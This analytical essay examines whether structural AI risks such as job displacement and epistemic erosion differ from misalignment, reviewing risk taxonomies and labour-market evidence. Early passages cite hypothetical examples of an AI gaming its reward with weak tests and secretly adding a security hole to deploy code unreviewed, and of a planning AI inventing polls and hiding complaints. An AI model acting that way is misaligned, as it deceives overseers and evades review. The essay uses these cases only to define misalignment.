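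The chapter on risk areas also gives a narrower argument for separating structural risk from misalignment. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, both in the AI system and its training. Specification gaming occurs when the training rewards something its designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave in unintended ways in new situations.

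They illustrate both with a system that writes software. During training, the system earns a reward for each of its changes that the company puts into use. The designers want good code, but the system learns to get its code accepted. It finds that it can earn more by writing weak tests, which its code passes even with subtle faults. Later, when the company gives it more freedom, it secretly adds a security hole that lets it put code into use without review.

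An examiner with perfect tools could find that goal inside the system. Shah and colleagues call a harmful output misaligned if it has an "intrinsic" reason, meaning one present in the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train another program to detect it from the system's internal activity. They conclude that, for a given input, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment. They add that nobody knows whether this will work in practice, particularly for systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

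The same examiner would find nothing wrong with the systems in the ten-firm example, because each has learned to do its customer's work cheaply and well. To discover the harm, the examiner would have to know how many firms were automating, where their workers spent their wages and whether those workers could find other jobs.

Research on groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) supports this argument. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Organisations of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than individual models, but did worse on ethical criteria. In another experiment, changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter a group's decision, even with identical models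 and instructions. This second result matters less here, because a different decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes collusion, information leaks and errors that spread between agents as hazards that tests of single agents cannot predict. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a system whose parts all comply with the rules can still become unsafe, depending on the parts' incentives and how they influence one another. The systems in question are small, artificial societies of AI agents, without the people, laws and habits of a labour market. Still, if inspecting the parts is not enough to establish that a group of AI agents is safe, it is unlikely to be enough for an economy.

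Some experts doubt that such interactions need their own class. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* called multi-agent systems more of a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. The survey also records the view that proper controls on deployed AI systems could limit coordinated cyberattacks. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because developers can forbid their systems from taking part in them. It is much less plausible for the ten firms, because developers sell the systems to write letters and keep accounts.

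Shah and colleagues say that misuse and mistakes, like structural risks, require looking beyond the model. For example, nobody can tell from a model alone whether the person asking it about locks is a burglar or a locksmith. The need to look beyond the model therefore explains why structural risks are separate from misalignment, but not why they are separate from misuse and mistakes.

A critic could reply that the group of systems is misaligned even if no member is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, as in "multi-multi alignment", the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people. But Shah and colleagues would class most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment as structural, because they reserve "misalignment" for a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds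 the difficulty that a well-aligned group would still have to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives outside it. The boundary is partly a choice about how to use a word, but DeepMind's narrower definition is useful because it picks out problems that work on a single model can address.

### Remedies and political disagreement

The ten-firm example shows why structural risks may need new norms or institutions. Retraining the AI systems would not help, and a promise among the firms would probably fail because each could gain 2.5 by breaking it. A tax of 4.5 on each firm that automates, equal to the sales its automation takes from the other nine, would work. A firm that automated alone would save 3, lose 0.5 in sales and pay 4.5 in tax, leaving it 2 worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax of this kind removes the excess automation entirely.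 They caution that every policy has costs and benefits outside their model.

However, norms and institutions also help with other kinds of risk. Shah and colleagues credit social norms, laws and police forces with preventing much deliberate harm. It would also be circular to class a risk as structural because it needs institutions, then leave it to institutions because it is structural. Someone has to show independently that changing the AI system would not be enough.

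Political disagreement is a more distinctive feature of these harms. In their fuller model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms in which AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage. Their formulas imply that the competing firms automate 65% of tasks, although the firms' owners would earn the most at 35%. If a government gave one-third of the weight to workers' income and two-thirds to profits, the best level by that weighting would be zero. Both owners and workers would gain if automation fell from 65% to 35%. How much further it should fall depends on how much workers matter relative to owners, which economists cannot settle with a better model.

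People also disagree about what AI systems should do. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that helps to plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It invents opinion polls to show public support and hides the complaints it receives. We can call the system misaligned even if residents could disagree about the layout, because its developer didn't want it to invent polls. An industry has no developer whose intentions could provide a similar standard.

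### The criteria that survive

The stricter version of the counterfactual test is the most dependable way to tell structural risk from misalignment. If a harm would still occur with every system aligned, it must have a cause other than misalignment. Under this test, the answer for the ten firms is the same whether they have one supplier or ten, and the flash crash counts as structural despite its speed. The test also fits the argument about examining models, because even a perfect inspection of every model would not detect these harms.

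An aligned system can still help a criminal, so the stricter test also needs the criterion about intent, which excludes misuse. Ordinary mistakes are excluded because they don't depend on interactions among many people or systems. Structural risks often develop over a long time and involve political disagreement, but they don't have to. The original question about changing one person or one system still helps show whether anyone could prevent the harm alone. Its answer should change when one company controls the market.

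The stricter test has a weakness because it defines "aligned" by the developer's intentions. A capable system that plans the dismissals for a firm might well predict the fall in spending. Under Shah and colleagues' broad notion of knowledge, it would then be causing the harm knowingly, and would count as aligned only because its developer wanted it to serve the firm. If the developer had told its systems not to contribute to mass unemployment, the same dismissals would count as misalignment.

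## How are AI risk taxonomies built, and do they agree on this class?

People who compile AI risk taxonomies tend either to combine published lists or to choose headings that suit a purpose, such as teaching students or briefing governments. Neither method involves applying the counterfactual test to each harm, so whether economic displacement and epistemic erosion are grouped together depends largely on the compilers' sorting rule.

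### A list made from 74 lists

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their searches and a first round of expert advice produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records up the queue. They already knew four papers to be essential, but a fault in the software put one of them several thousand places back, so they switched to a different model, which brought the paper up almost at once. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations raised the total to 65 by March 2025 and 74 by the end of that year.

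To qualify for the database, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover more than one sector. The team excluded commentaries and documents that discussed sources of risk only in the abstract. These rules are sensible for a database of risks, but they favour writers who treat structural risk as one entry in a list over those who treat it as a way of looking at every entry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, for example, would probably have failed under both exclusions, because it is a short commentary about causes and deliberately offers no list.

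Five researchers then copied out each risk as its authors had presented it. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries, and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the same number of source documents. The number of entries is closer to a count of mentions than a count of separate dangers. An entry can be a category or one of its subcategories, so a document with a heading on privacy and a sub-heading on leaked data adds two. If thirty documents mention job loss, the database contains job loss at least thirty times.

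The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took a published taxonomy, tried to place a sample of entries in it, revised it to account for those that didn't fit, and tried again. They built two taxonomies this way because some authors sort risks by cause and others by the resulting harm, and no single scheme could serve both.

### Three questions about cause

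The scheme for causes classifies each risk by who or what causes it (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. Coders attributed 42% of entries to AI systems, 38% to people and 20% to "other". They classed 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unclear, and 62% as arising after release.

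The question about who or what acts has no answer that fits a structural risk. The team started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which had an option called "environment" for dangers that come from outside the system. The coders found they used it only when a risk had no actor. The final version puts such cases under "other", along with harms from the interaction of people and AI and entries that don't make the cause clear. A harm that emerges from competition among hundreds of firms can therefore get the same label as a harm whose cause was left unexplained.

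Intent is hard to classify when someone foresees a harm but does not aim to cause it. If a manager dismisses staff to save money, knowing that they will struggle to find other work, their hardship is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. On a natural reading of the scheme, that makes the harm intentional, whereas Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk only works if foreseeing a harm differs from intending it. This may be why Slattery and colleagues found that authors presented inequality and worsening employment as intentional (35% of entries) more often than as unintentional (22%). Entries most often attributed these harms to humans (46%).

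The heading closest to epistemic erosion is pollution of the information ecosystem. Only 5% of its entries were coded as intentional, and the most common entity was "other", at 41%. These figures make epistemic erosion look more structural than economic displacement, but they are weak evidence. The percentages imply only about 22 entries on information and about 54 on employment, and the coders recorded how authors described a risk, whether or not the description was right.

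The team could not code about one entry in seven under this scheme. Of these 245 entries, 136 gave too little information, and 87, such as a heading on regulation that didn't explain how regulation would do harm, did not describe a risk. Others were too broad. The team's example is "damage to political and economic institutions", a phrase that someone looking for structural risks would want to follow up. Grey and Segerie cite an earlier version of the database as evidence that many risks don't fit a single category. That may be true, but the uncoded entries are weak evidence for it, because most were left uncoded for lack of detail and not because they fit two categories.

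One person coded each entry and took doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

### Seven domains of harm

The team based its harm scheme on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Over several rounds of changes, the team revised that taxonomy's six areas into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Job loss falls under the socioeconomic domain, the loss of a shared reality under misinformation, and misalignment under AI system safety.

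The MIT team puts the two standard examples of structural risk in different domains. They took this separation from Weidinger's taxonomy, which already had one area for misinformation and another for environmental and socioeconomic harms, rather than deriving it from the 1,725 entries. They accept that using a borrowed scheme affects how they interpret everything they sort with it.

Neither harm fits neatly into one subdomain. An office worker who loses her job to software comes under inequality and employment quality, while an illustrator who loses commissions to a model that imitates her style comes under the devaluation of human effort. Epistemic erosion is more scattered. The subdomain on the information ecosystem mostly concerns highly personalised content that leaves people with different pictures of the world. The regional newspapers had nearly the opposite problem, because they all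 drew on the same press releases. A decline in critical thinking falls under a different subdomain, the loss of human agency.

The socioeconomic domain also mixes results with causes. It lists competition between developers and governance failure alongside job loss and environmental damage, even though the first two would help cause the others. Dafoe's 2019 slide had a similar problem, since it listed sources of risk under a heading that named a class of risks.

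The subdomain on inequality and employment appears in 44% of the documents in the database, while the one on the information ecosystem appears in only 16%. In the team's document-by-document coding, that 16% is twelve documents. Nine of them also cover employment, but most of the documents that cover employment don't cover the information ecosystem. Some of the gap may come from the coding, because each entry could go in only one subdomain, and the coders could easily have put a passage about lost trust under disinformation.

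### When "systemic" means large

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review led by Risto Uuk, also works from published literature but looks only for large-scale harm. The researchers searched three academic databases for exact phrases such as "systemic risk", "structural harm" and "existential risk" alongside terms for AI. About 25% of the results they checked were relevant, compared with about 13% in an earlier, looser search. The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and 86 documents reached the final review.

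The taxonomy lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include "economy", which covers the labour market, and "information", which covers communication and "epistemic processes more generally", so economic displacement and epistemic erosion both count as systemic risks. But the categories also include "warfare" and "control", which covers misaligned and rogue AI systems. The taxonomy uses the definition of systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act, which is based on the reach and severity of a harm, and a misaligned system could do harm on a large scale.

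They conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, like climate change. That is a good description of job loss across an economy but a poor one of a rogue AI system or a nuclear attack, which their definition puts in the same class. The conclusion seems to use the narrower, structural meaning of "systemic", while the list of categories uses the wider one.

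The 50 sources of risk similarly overlap with the categories. Misaligned objectives are listed as a source, although misalignment is also part of the "control" category, and the ability to automate jobs is a source of a risk that consists partly of job loss. According to the paper, this is a first version from a rapid review, with fuller coding to follow, and it describes what academics have written without judging how plausible it is.

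### Headings chosen for a purpose

Grey and Segerie wrote a textbook, so they needed a few classes that students could remember and use to think about interventions. They sort risks by primary responsibility into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks. They rate severity separately, on a scale from harm to one person to human extinction. This avoids the difficulty with the AI Act's definition, because a misaligned system can be catastrophic without being classed as "systemic".

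Grey and Segerie then split the systemic class by how the damage unfolds. A decisive risk passes a tipping point and cascades faster than people can respond, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the market. An accumulative risk builds to catastrophe through many smaller harms. They put epistemic erosion and mass unemployment in the accumulative group, along with the concentration of power, the lock-in of present values and people's growing dependence on AI. The decisive group covers fast crashes, which DeepMind's definition leaves out.

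More unusually, they keep a separate list of "risk amplifiers", which make harms of every class more likely or more severe. The list includes races between developers and failures of collective action. These are structural causes in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and they can contribute to a cyberattack or a misaligned system as easily as to mass unemployment. The scheme therefore treats structure both as an influence on all risks and as a class of its own, though it calls only the class "systemic". This is probably the tidiest answer to the objection that every risk has structural causes.

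Both editions of the International AI Safety Report divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", but the third class changed a good deal between them. In 2025 it had six chapters, on the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In 2026 it had two, on human autonomy and the labour market, the only topic kept from 2025. Some of the 2025 topics did not fit well in a class for the effects of widespread deployment. A privacy harm, for example, can come from a single model leaking one patient's medical records.

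Epistemic erosion has never had its own chapter in the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition covered manipulation of public opinion under malicious use. The 2026 edition did much the same, and put its evidence on weakened critical thinking in the chapter on autonomy. Consistent with this, the MIT team coded a 2025 document by Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, as covering employment but not the information ecosystem. That document is almost certainly the 2025 edition.

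Bengio is also a co-chair of the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), arranges its findings by subject. One chapter covers economic implications, and another covers information, human rights and democracy. The panel doesn't claim to cover every risk. It also considers benefits, which would be hard to fit under headings such as misuse and malfunction. Subject headings probably also suit governments, because a labour ministry and a media regulator can each turn to the relevant chapter.

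Some risks don't fit neatly into that arrangement. The United Nations panel warns that AI-mediated news could damage the finances of journalism, which is primarily an economic effect, but it does so in a passage about shared reality. The panel also describes sycophancy as both an alignment failure and a "systemic risk", where "systemic" seems to mean little more than widespread.

### Where the two harms end up

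| Scheme | Sorts by | Economic displacement | Epistemic erosion | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Kind of harm | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Mainly misinformation; partly human-computer interaction | AI system safety |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Who acts, intent, timing | Most often human; intent unclear | Most often "other"; intent unclear | Most often AI; intentional |
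| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Scale, then subject | Systemic: economy | Systemic: information | Systemic: control |
| Grey and Segerie | Primary responsibility | Systemic, accumulative | Systemic, accumulative | Own class |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | How the harm arises | Systemic | No chapter; manipulation under malicious use | Malfunctions |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | How the harm arises | Systemic | Split between malicious use and systemic | Malfunctions |
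| United Nations panel | Subject | Economic implications | Information, with human rights and democracy | No class; loss of control discussed under AI agents |

Only Grey and Segerie put economic displacement and epistemic erosion wholly in one class and misalignment in another. The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes close, but treats part of epistemic erosion as malicious use. Schemes that sort by subject separate the two harms because wages and public knowledge have little in common, even though the harms come about in the same way.

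Sorting risks by cause does not necessarily group economic displacement with epistemic erosion. The MIT team's causal scheme gives the two harms different profiles because it classifies risks by which entity acted and has no category for harms that many actors contribute to, none of them decisively. To group the two harms by their spread-out responsibility, a taxonomy's compilers have to include a class for it. Sorting by scale does group the two harms, but it also puts misalignment with them, so it does not support classing them apart from misalignment.

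### How much the agreement is worth

The schemes agree most about economic displacement. Every scheme with a systemic class includes job loss in it, and the MIT database suggests that the concern is common well beyond these few documents. But the schemes have borrowed a great deal from one another, so their agreement does not show that several groups of experts reached the same conclusion independently.

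The 74 documents in the MIT database include three papers from the series that produced Weidinger's taxonomy. All three cover employment, so related work by overlapping groups of authors counts three times towards the 44%. That work also supplied the starting headings for the domains. Uuk is an author of both the MIT paper and the review of systemic risks, which took its search terms partly from eight earlier papers, at least five of them in the MIT database. Grey and Segerie cite the MIT database, and their split between decisive and accumulative risks follows earlier work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

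Searching by keyword also biases which sources a review includes. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reviews documents that use phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal impact", so nearly all its sources already accepted some version of the idea. Such a review can show what people put in the class, but not whether researchers in general find the class useful, because those who don't use these terms are much less likely to appear in the results.

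Fifteen taxonomies that copied a category from one source support it much less than fifteen that arrived at it separately, and nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 74 taxonomies are independent. A borrowed category can still be sound. A compiler may keep one because it worked well when tested, and the MIT team did test its categories against hundreds of entries and change those that failed. Borrowing also leaves room for disagreement, since Bengio has led two assessments that arrange the same harms differently.

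Even independent agreement would only show that many list-makers consider a harm worth including, not that the harm is likely or severe. The MIT database doesn't record likelihood or severity, but work such as MIT's expert survey assesses them.

### Whether overlapping classes are a defect

Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies cover a wide range of risks, with the drawback that one risk can fall into several categories. This matters for counting, because each entry has to go in one category or be counted twice. The MIT team accepts that its domains overlap, but its coders still chose the single most relevant one for each entry. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors, and whichever domain the coders choose, the other's total is lower.

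Overlap does much less harm in a checklist. The MIT team suggests that developers go through the 24 subdomains when they review a design. Reviewers lose a few minutes if a problem comes up under two headings, but they may miss it if it comes up under none, so broad, overlapping headings are better for this purpose than neat ones with gaps. For example, reviewers could easily miss a slow decline in local reporting, because "misinformation" sounds like false statements and "employment" sounds like harm to the reporters themselves.

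Classification causes problems when a company or a government uses a class to decide what to leave to others. Suppose a developer excludes structural risks from its technical work, and its list allows only one label per harm. If the list puts epistemic erosion under "structural", the developer could also omit the parts that come from misuse or from a sycophantic model, even though it is well placed to deal with both. Allowing two labels per harm would prevent that. It would also make the totals harder to add up, but this is a minor drawback unless the list is mainly meant to produce totals.

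## Does economic displacement fit the definition?

Economic displacement easily passes the stricter counterfactual test, because aligning every AI system would not bring the lost jobs back. It fits two other parts of the definition less clearly. A structural harm must be unintended, but employers dismiss people on purpose and a developer may set out to automate work. The definition also requires a harm, and past waves of automation often ended with more paid work than before.

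### From cheaper tasks to lower wages

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat automation as a decision about cost. An employer compares the cost of a person doing a task with the cost of an AI system doing it, including failed attempts and human checking of the result. Suppose a clerk earns £20 an hour and takes an hour to settle an insurance claim. An AI system does the same for £3 of computing, plus £5 for a colleague on the same pay to spend 15 minutes checking it. The insurer saves £12 on each claim. If checking took 55 minutes, the total would be about £21 and the insurer would keep the clerk.

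An insurer that uses software to settle claims for £8 each can lower its prices, and its rivals lose customers until they follow. As in the ten-firm example, they may follow even if all of them end up worse off. A clerk who wants to keep settling claims by hand has to compete with software that does it for £8, so her pay could fall by more than half without her losing the job. Even if her employer never buys the software, she is in a poor position to ask for a pay rise.

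Lower prices can also create work, because people buy more of what has become cheaper. In this example, each claim needs a quarter of the human time it used to, so 1,000 claims take 250 hours instead of 1,000. The insurers would have to settle 4,000 claims to need as many hours as before. If they settle 1,400, they need 350 hours, and new kinds of work, in insurance or elsewhere, have to supply the other 650. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. The net effect on employment is negative as long as extra sales and new tasks replace fewer hours than were lost.

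Shortfalls in new jobs have not usually lasted long. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also report that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million a year on balance. Counting only existing firms would have shown job losses even though total employment was growing.

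The new work can take years to arrive, however, so the speed of automation matters. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI capability immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, because firms need time to expand. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about 0.25%, and the dip closes after about seven years. Lost hours are an imperfect measure of harm, since in the long run people in the model work less because they are richer. Still, the faster version of the same change does more damage, which is another reason not to make slowness part of the definition of structural risk.

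### The gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from US payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over the tasks involved, and divided them into fifths. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed fifths therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

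Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. That is consistent with the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI had not affected overall employment. Base pay hardly differed between exposed jobs and others, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which might change first. The study therefore has evidence of job losses, much less evidence of wage losses, and no direct evidence of lost bargaining power, the three losses that make up economic displacement.

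The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had become less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do, they also found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but showed no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is perhaps the best reason to suspect AI in particular, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect these two groups of occupations differently.

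Exposed jobs differ from others in several ways, though. They are more likely to require a degree and to be doable from home. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs for workers aged 22 to 25, after the researchers adjusted for other job features.

| Allowing for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
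| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

After adjusting for all three, the difference is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education accounts for most of that change, which is hard to interpret. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But language models are also good at the sort of written, standardised knowledge that degree courses teach. If that is why exposed graduates fared worse, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. They treat the two estimates, about 18 points and about 9, as the ends of a range.

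The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Results from the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

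### Remote work or AI?

Programmers, analysts and copywriters can work from home, and language models can do much of their work. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs therefore also means comparing jobs that went remote with jobs that did not. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the two effects using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they examined each factor separately, much higher AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both factors in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

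A plausible reason is that new employees learn less when their colleagues are all at home, so firms prefer people who already know the job. Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* reports that Lambert and Schindler found a raw fall of 29% in entry-level hiring and a rise of more than 5% in senior hiring between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. They also found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where remote work is unlikely to explain it.

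The timing partly supports Lambert and Schindler. David Deming, a Harvard economist, pointed out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. Firms were also slow to adopt AI after the release. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* cites a US Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. Employees may have adopted it well before their firms did, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys that put adoption among US workers at close to half by 2025. Still, it's hard to see how a technology that so few firms said they used could have caused much of the fall in hiring in 2022 and 2023.

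AI could more easily have caused the decline after November 2022. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic relative to other jobs, and by that month it was back to about where it had been in 2018 and 2019. A mere correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years and took these jobs about 17 points below their old position. This also counts against interest rates as the cause, an explanation associated with Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who think the AI diagnosis is flawed. Rates rose sharply from March 2022, but the gap kept widening even after they steadied and came down. The interest-rate row in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure behind it predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

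Deming has also suggested that remote work and AI may be linked causes of the lost hiring. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks in a form that machines could read. A manager who has learned to send a junior employee written instructions and get a file back can send the same instructions to a language model. If he's right, some of the lost hiring needed both changes, and no statistical method can divide that part between them. If remote work alone was responsible, young people have still lost out, arguably for structural reasons, but their loss is not economic displacement by AI.

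### Unemployment and the national totals

A drop in junior hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment, because people who can't get one kind of job often take another. A law graduate who works in a warehouse, for example, counts as employed. At the ADP firms, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because jobs less exposed to AI made up most of the difference.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to look for a rise in unemployment among new graduates. They chose June to August 2026 because that year's graduates were looking for work and AI might by then have been common enough in workplaces to affect them. Graduate unemployment did not rise sharply compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates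 or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. They also found some evidence linking unemployment to remote work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reads the trend across groups in a similar way. It reports that unemployment had risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so something else was probably weakening the whole market. This does not rule out an additional effect of AI on exposed jobs, which the payroll study measures.

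National totals show even less sign of displacement. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption to the broader labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the Budget Lab still had no clear signal a year later.

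*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a more worrying figure, which appeared in November 2026. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States is 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, below its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired, which matches the payroll study. But the estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, and they accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

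It remains unclear how much displacement AI has caused. Esposito and Zhang compared job gains and losses across industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no relation to language-model exposure. They note that either slow adoption or no effect at all would produce that result. Official statistics also record cuts at existing firms sooner than jobs at new ones, which can exaggerate the net loss for years. Researchers probably still need data that connect each firm's use of AI with whom it hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make that connection because ADP removes the names of firms from its records. Even with the names, they would have had to check whether the firms that adopted AI were already planning to shrink.

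### What an employer intends

A manager who deliberately replaces forty clerks with software intends to stop paying for their work, but she only foresees that some of them will spend months unemployed. This distinction may seem artificial, since she saves money precisely because the clerks stop receiving it. One way to test it is to ask whether her plan would fail if the harm did not happen. If all forty found better jobs the next morning, she would save just as much and would probably be relieved.

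By contrast, a factory owner who buys AI systems to break a union does intend the harm, because his plan would fail if the workers kept their bargaining power. It would still be odd to call this misuse, because the developer may be glad to sell the systems for that purpose. This harm therefore has no obvious place among the four areas of risk. The lower wages that follow at other factories, whose owners had no such aim, are easier to class as structural.

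So "nobody intends it" is mostly true of the aggregate harm but false of many individual decisions. No insurer sets out to lower the pay of clerks across the country or to leave too little new work for them. A large developer that markets its systems as substitutes for staff is a partial exception, because it wants that substitution to happen at every customer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Anthropic sells the kind of systems he was warning about. Foreseeing the loss is different from wanting it, but a developer in that position can't claim that the harm was a surprise.

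Intent is even harder to find in the evidence on hiring than in the example of the clerks. An employer who doesn't replace a junior analyst when she leaves hasn't dismissed anyone, and the person who would have got the job never finds out. Thousands of such decisions could produce the gap in the payroll data without any manager choosing to put someone out of work.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has displaced. According to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, US firms announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, or 4.5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, so that number may be too high. It could just as well be too low, because it excludes unfilled vacancies.

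If managers can also decline to automate without losing ground to competitors, displacement looks more like a set of separate decisions for which each of them could answer. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but says that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. A firm loses little by holding back when most experiments fail, so competitive pressure may be fairly weak at present. In that case, the structural account fits the market as it could become better than the market as it is. Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised systems arrive, which would leave managers less room to refuse.

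### When no firm wants to train beginners

The ten-firm example depended on dismissed workers spending less. The fall in junior hiring points to another way firms could harm themselves collectively, which may fit the evidence better. In a hypothetical example, an accountancy firm pays a trainee £30,000 a year for routine work worth £28,000, so training her costs £2,000 a year. If software can then do the same work for £3,000 a year, her work is worth only that much to the firm, and the cost of training her rises to £27,000 a year. Once qualified, she can join a competitor that paid for none of her training.

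Each firm would now rather hire accountants someone else has trained. If they all do, the profession will run short of experienced people in ten or fifteen years. A single firm that keeps training its own can't prevent this and may go out of business trying. The software is aligned throughout, and nobody wants the shortage. The shortage therefore meets the stricter test and the intent criterion more clearly than dismissals do.

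Firms can respond, for example by paying trainees less or requiring them to stay for a few years, and employers complained about competitors poaching their trainees long before AI. Even so, there are early signs of the problem. According to the report that Irwin and Brown describe, young workers could lose the chance to gain experience. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries with widespread AI use, but had hardly changed across the broader economy.

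### Ordinary technological change

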